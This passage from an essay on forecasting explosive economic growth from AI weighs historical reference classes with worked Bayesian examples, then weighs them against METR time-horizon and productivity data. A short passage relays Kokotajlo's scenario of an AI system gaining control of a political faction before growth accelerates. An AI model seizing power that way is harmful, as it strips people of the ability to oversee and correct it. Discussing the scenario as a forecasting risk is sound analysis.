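AI could resemble either change. If it helps people work faster but every task still needs a person, it is like farming, because both get more from the limiting input without replacing it. Population growth would no longer absorb the gains, but each improvement would bring only a one-time gain, so growth would still depend on how often new improvements arrived. If AI can do the work alone, it is more like coal.

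The historical record doesn't entirely support this division. In Kremer's rough figures, the world population grew about sixteen times as fast from 5000 BC to the year 1 as it had in the previous five thousand years, even though land remained a limit. If those figures are even roughly right, growth can speed up a great deal without anyone replacing the scarce input. In Kremer's theory, growth sped up because more people had more ideas. AI could likewise add researchers while people still did most other work.

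## How to weight the historical cases together

A forecaster who can't decide whether AI is more like coal, farming or electricity can average the forecasts from all three, weighting each by how plausible the comparison is. Statisticians often do the same with rival models. The result still depends on judgement, but the forecaster can see where judgement enters and how much each judgement affects the result.

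### Averaging over reference classes

Each class needs three numbers. Its prior weight is the probability that it is the right guide, before the forecaster looks at some chosen set of data. Its likelihood says how probable those data were if the class is the right guide. Its forecast is the chance of the outcome in question if the class is the right guide. Then

updated weight = prior weight × likelihood ÷ (sum of prior weight × likelihood over all classes)

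combined forecast = sum of (updated weight × forecast) over all classes

The comparison is fair only if every reference class implies a figure for the data used. Growth in world output from 2000 to 2019, which averaged about 3.7% a year, meets this condition.

As an example, we can estimate the chance that economic growth passes 30% a year within 20 years of the arrival of AI that can do most human work. All the inputs are illustrative.

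| Class | Implied world growth, 2000–19 | Likelihood | Chance of explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long acceleration | 5.4% | 0.24 | 50% |
| Growth modes | 4.4% | 0.78 | 45% |
| Past technologies | 3.1% | 0.84 | 5% |
| Temporary booms | 2.5% | 0.49 | 3% |

The implied growth rates come from Roodman's fitted curve, from the four-term version of Hanson's model, and from assuming that the growth of the 1980s and 1990s continued. The 2.5% for temporary booms is a guess at how far growth would have slowed if the post-war boom had still been fading. The likelihood is e^(−miss² ÷ 2), where the miss is the gap between implied and actual growth in percentage points. This formula assumes a typical error of one point.

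The last column needs more judgement. If AI put the world back on Roodman's curve, growth would take about 55 years to rise from today's 3% to 30%, but only 20 years if it started at the 7% that the curve implies for an economy the size of the 2019 world economy. Computers can also multiply faster than people. A 50% chance is a compromise between these considerations.

The 45% estimate from growth modes multiplies a 60% chance that AI starts a new mode by a 75% chance that growth then passes 30% in time. Past jumps were easily large enough, so the main doubt is whether AI would cause one. The estimate from past technologies is low because neither electricity nor computers added much more than one percentage point to growth. The estimate from booms is about 3%, which Laplace's rule gives because none of the 28 periods of very fast growth that Pritchett and Summers listed came near 30%.

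### Two sets of weights

People who know this material well disagree about the prior weights. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano favours smooth acceleration for its simplicity, while another participant leans towards abrupt changes but admits to being confused about the right priors.

Suppose one forecaster finds Kremer's theory of population and ideas convincing and gives the four classes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Another distrusts figures from before 1700 and prefers the best-measured record, and so gives the same classes 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%.

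With the theory-led weights, the product for growth modes is 0.30 × 0.78 = 0.234. It is 0.096 for long acceleration, 0.168 for past technologies and 0.049 for booms, and the four products add up to 0.547. The updated weight of growth modes is therefore 0.234 ÷ 0.547, or 43%.

| Class | Theory-led weight, before and after | Data-led weight, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Long acceleration | 40% → 18% | 10% → 3% |
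| Growth modes | 30% → 43% | 20% → 22% |
| Past technologies | 20% → 31% | 50% → 60% |
| Temporary booms | 10% → 9% | 20% → 14% |
| **Chance of explosive growth** | **35% → 30%** | **17% → 15%** |

Two decades of growth data cut the weight of long acceleration by more than half but barely change the combined forecast. With the theory-led weights, a little over half of the lost weight goes to growth modes, which give nearly the same forecast as long acceleration. With the data-led weights, most of it goes to past technologies, but long acceleration started with only 10%, so little weight moves.

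The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Theory-led (30%) | Data-led (15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for growth modes is 20% or 80% | 19% or 45% | 10% or 23% |
| Forecast for past technologies is 1% or 20% | 29% or 34% | 13% or 24% |
| Forecast for long acceleration is 20% or 80% | 25% or 35% | 14% or 16% |
| Falling birth rates explain the slowdown, so the likelihood of long acceleration is 0.84 | 36% | 18% |
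| Hanson's preferred version replaces the four-term one | 24% | 10% |

The forecast for growth modes affects the combined forecast most under both sets of weights, though the one for past technologies matters almost as much under the data-led forecaster's weights. Both forecasts are mainly judgements about AI. Better population estimates for the year 1000 would change the weights but couldn't show whether AI will start a new growth mode.

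The combined forecast also can't go above 50% or below 3%, whatever the weights, because those are the highest and lowest forecasts in the table. Someone who arrives at 90% must disagree with at least one of the class forecasts, so arguing about weights won't resolve the disagreement.

### Four classes, one Industrial Revolution

Averaging the reference classes treats them as competing alternatives. Nearly all of them rely on Britain's industrial take-off, so agreement between two or three of them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent cases would be.

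The long-acceleration class gets most of its statistical support from the rise in growth after 1700. The growth-modes class has only two jumps in output, and one is British industrialisation. The class of past technologies draws on steady growth in America, which had borrowed British machines, and East Asia's booms relied on techniques developed by earlier industrialisers. If historians changed their minds about why Britain took off, forecasts from all these classes might have to change together.

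Only the change to farming and the early growth spurts, such as Song China's, are clearly independent of Britain. A forecaster who used only these cases would have one very slow acceleration and several booms that ended.

A standard formula shows how little extra classes add when their errors are related. If n forecasts are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of

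n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. With r at 0.7, which is again only illustrative, four classes are worth 1.3 independent ones and ten are worth 1.4. No number of further classes would bring the total above 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43.

Dependence causes a different problem when a forecaster gives every class the same weight. The four forecasts in the example average 26%. If the forecaster splits past technologies into steam, electricity, cars and computers, each with a forecast of 5%, there are seven classes and the average falls to 17%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. The forecaster can avoid this by first assigning a weight to each group of related classes and then dividing it among the group's members.

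### Kokotajlo's case against "outside view"

Some forecasters think that the whole exercise borrows authority it hasn't earned. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo was once enthusiastic about the outside view, but in *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) he recommends that people stop using the phrase. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class. Kokotajlo lists several other things that people now call by the same name:

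- extrapolating a trend
- deferring to experts or to common opinion
- correcting for a suspected bias by an intuitive amount
- distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction
- stating a prior that comes from intuition

Daniel Kokotajlo's "Taboo 'Outside View'" lists Cotra's model of when transformative AI will arrive under both outside views and inside views. Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20% of uses of the term "outside view" involve a reference class.

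The confusion matters because the evidence for the outside view is evidence for using reference classes. When someone says that explosive growth is unlikely "on the outside view", the listener can't tell whether the claim rests on a dataset or just on a feeling that such growth sounds too wild. Kokotajlo thinks each method on the list has its uses, but he wants people to name the one they are using.

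He also criticises the habit of making some outside-view forecasts and some inside-view forecasts and then averaging them with intuitive weights. He argues that research on forecasting tournaments doesn't recommend this. The criticism applies to the worked example too, since its prior weights are intuitive. Writing the weights down lets a critic change one and see how the forecast changes, but it doesn't make them better founded.

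Eliezer Yudkowsky made a sharper objection in the discussion of the post. Outside views did well in experiments where people drew another sample "from the same bag", such as by predicting how late they would buy Christmas presents from how late they had bought them in earlier years. Successful forecasters might extend a straight line by five years after it had held for twenty, but they didn't collect five historical events with the same outcome and declare that a sixth belonged with them. His rule is that if the new case differs from the examples more than the examples differ from one another, the argument is only an analogy.

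By that rule, most of the classes in this dispute are analogies. The AI in question could do most human work, unlike electricity, cars or computers. The best candidate for a genuine reference class is the record of national growth accelerations, which has dozens of cases and worked well for predicting China's slowdown. But it fits AI-driven world growth poorly, because none of the countries in it was growing at the technological frontier.

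Defenders of base rates made several replies. One commenter argued that the difference is a matter of degree, since even assuming that this year will resemble the last ten is a judgement, though a much easier one. The commenter also doubted that reference classes are more open to wishful thinking than other methods, and preferred to criticise bad uses one by one. A later review of *Taboo “Outside View”* adds that misuse is no reason to abandon a term, since people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy".

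Another reviewer keeps both terms but defines them more broadly, using "outside view" for looking for patterns and "inside view" for looking for mechanisms. The reviewer still agrees that calling Hanson's growth modes an outside view makes the argument sound stronger than it is.

Yudkowsky's rule can't be applied mechanically, because there is no agreed way to measure how similar two technologies are, which is the reference class problem again. He is right, however, about where the evidence for reference classes comes from. Their good record in predicting road costs gives almost no support to a forecast based on two economic revolutions. Analogies can still be informative, but the main reason to use them here is that the alternatives, such as models of an economy full of artificial workers, have no track record either.

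### Why either reading of history may be enough

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky uses history to argue that a growth explosion is plausible, not to estimate its probability. He is responding to people who say that transformative AI this century would break a pattern of constant growth, so anyone who predicts it has to meet a very high burden of proof. If growth has accelerated for thousands of years, there is no such pattern. If history is instead a series of separate growth modes, the modern one is much shorter and faster than those before it, and a still faster one is possible. Either reading is enough for his argument, though he thinks the case is a bit weaker if it has to rely on growth modes.

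He points out that the two readings also lead to similar forecasts. Suppose the next mode doubles the economy every two years, which is slow by Hanson's standards. Even if it lasted for twenty doublings, more than any earlier mode, it would be over in forty years.

The worked example supports Karnofsky on this point. If the theory-led forecaster moves all the prior weight on smooth acceleration to growth modes, the combined forecast rises from 30% to 33%. Moving the weight on both classes to past technologies would cut the forecast to about 5%. For this forecast, then, whether growth before 1700 was smooth or jumpy matters less than whether the modern growth rate is a lasting feature of technological economies.

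Karnofsky's conclusion removes one reason for dismissing explosive growth, but doesn't establish how likely such growth is. Both readings also depend on the same British take-off, so they are not independent evidence for the same conclusion. A third reading, that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off, gives no reason to expect another jump.

### What growth figures may miss

Another of Kokotajlo's objections applies even to a perfect growth forecast. He cares most about when people lose most of their ability to prevent an AI disaster, and he thinks this could easily happen before growth in world output speeds up. Faster growth would be an effect of AI, so using output trends to predict AI is like using temperature records to predict how much fuel people will burn.

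The two events could also require different AI abilities. To speed up the world economy, AI has to be cheaper than human workers in many jobs, and firms have to build robots and factories. But a single system might be enough to control a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run.

His historical example is European conquest. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't pick up strongly until around 1850. Anyone watching only world output would have missed one of the largest shifts of power in history.

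Kokotajlo grants that the parallel is far from perfect and that growth might speed up first. His scenarios show that the order is uncertain, but not which order is more likely. The 15% and 30% in the worked example are about growth, so the scenarios don't change them. But because the order is uncertain, a low chance of explosive growth doesn't imply a low chance of disaster, and ordinary growth figures are weak evidence that AI is harmless.

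### When direct evidence should outweigh history

Direct evidence deserves more weight than a historical class when it measures something closer to the question and has a better record of prediction. Whether it does depends on the question. Forecasters can now use measurements of AI itself to estimate when AI will be able to do most human work, but they have much less direct evidence about what the economy will do afterwards.

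The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR defines an AI system's time horizon as the length of task it completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, in late 2028, after about six more doublings.

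The doubling time of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that one kind of systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would shift the 2028 date by only about four months.

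Equal proportional increases in task length may not be equally hard, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

Forecasts from this trend have a short but useful record. In January 2026, Cotra used it to predict a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, up from about five, and she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November figure of 27 hours comes from different tasks, so it can't show whether her original forecast was right, but that forecast may have been better than it looked in March.

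It is less clear what the horizon means for ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that even an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. The tasks are mostly in software and are cleaner than real work, and the human times are closer to a new hire's than to an experienced employee's.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons estimated from METR's trend with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. At METR's doubling time, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about a year and a half, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

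Models are also weak at work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

Even with these faults, time horizons are a much better guide to when capable AI will arrive than a curve fitted to output since 10,000 BCE, and can replace it for that purpose. The worked example still needs its historical classes, because it starts by assuming that the AI exists. Suppose the METR results raise someone's estimate of the chance of such AI by 2040 from 50% to 80%. The chance that it arrives by then and sets off explosive growth within 20 years rises from 15% to 24% with the theory-led weights, and from about 8% to 12% with the data-led ones, so the two forecasts still differ by a factor of two.

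### Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development

Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is one kind of capability evidence that does bear on what happens afterwards, because it suggests that the loop from output to ideas may be starting again in one industry. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at one leading AI company. According to the summary in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI.

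Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind that update, had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. A single new measurement then changed his and his colleagues' forecast more than any argument about the Industrial Revolution could have. They now expect such AI in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

That is reasonable for a forecast about AI research, though outsiders will find the evidence hard to assess. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

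The result bears less directly on economic growth. Suppose it raises the forecast for long acceleration from 50% to 70% and the forecast for growth modes from 45% to 60%. The combined forecast then rises from 30% to 40% with the theory-led weights and from 15% to 19% with the data-led ones. A larger change would need evidence that faster research in one company leads to faster growth in industries that build, transport and care for things.

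### What productivity figures add

Productivity statistics measure the economy directly, so they should eventually provide that evidence. The latest American figures are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| 2007–19 | 1.5% |
| Since late 2019 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
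| Third quarter of 2026, annualised | 4.9% |

The last figure is the highest since 2020, but it covers only three months, and the first estimate was 3.6%. Growth since 2019 is clearly higher than in the previous business cycle and almost the same as the average since 1947.

AI probably explains little of the productivity improvement so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, conclude that AI's effect on total productivity growth appears small and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, when most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. The signs are stronger in the information sector, the industry closest to AI. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity there has grown much faster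 than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the whole economy.

Labour's share of output in American business also fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The comparison between labour and land would lead us to expect this. But profits per unit of output in non-financial companies rose by almost 19% in a year, so higher profit margins could explain much of the fall.

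These figures can replace guesses about how AI is affecting the economy now. They are weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do most human work, because slow growth at this stage fits nearly every view. For example, suppose growth near 2.4% was 95% likely if no growth explosion follows and 85% likely if one does. Seeing that growth should lower a 30% forecast of an explosion only to about 28%.

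Adding the boosts from electricity and computers to the long-run average suggests productivity growth of less than 4% a year. Several years above 5%, outside a recovery from recession, would be hard to reconcile with a forecast based on past technologies. That would be strong evidence against business as usual, but growth would still be far below 30%, so the size of the acceleration would remain uncertain.
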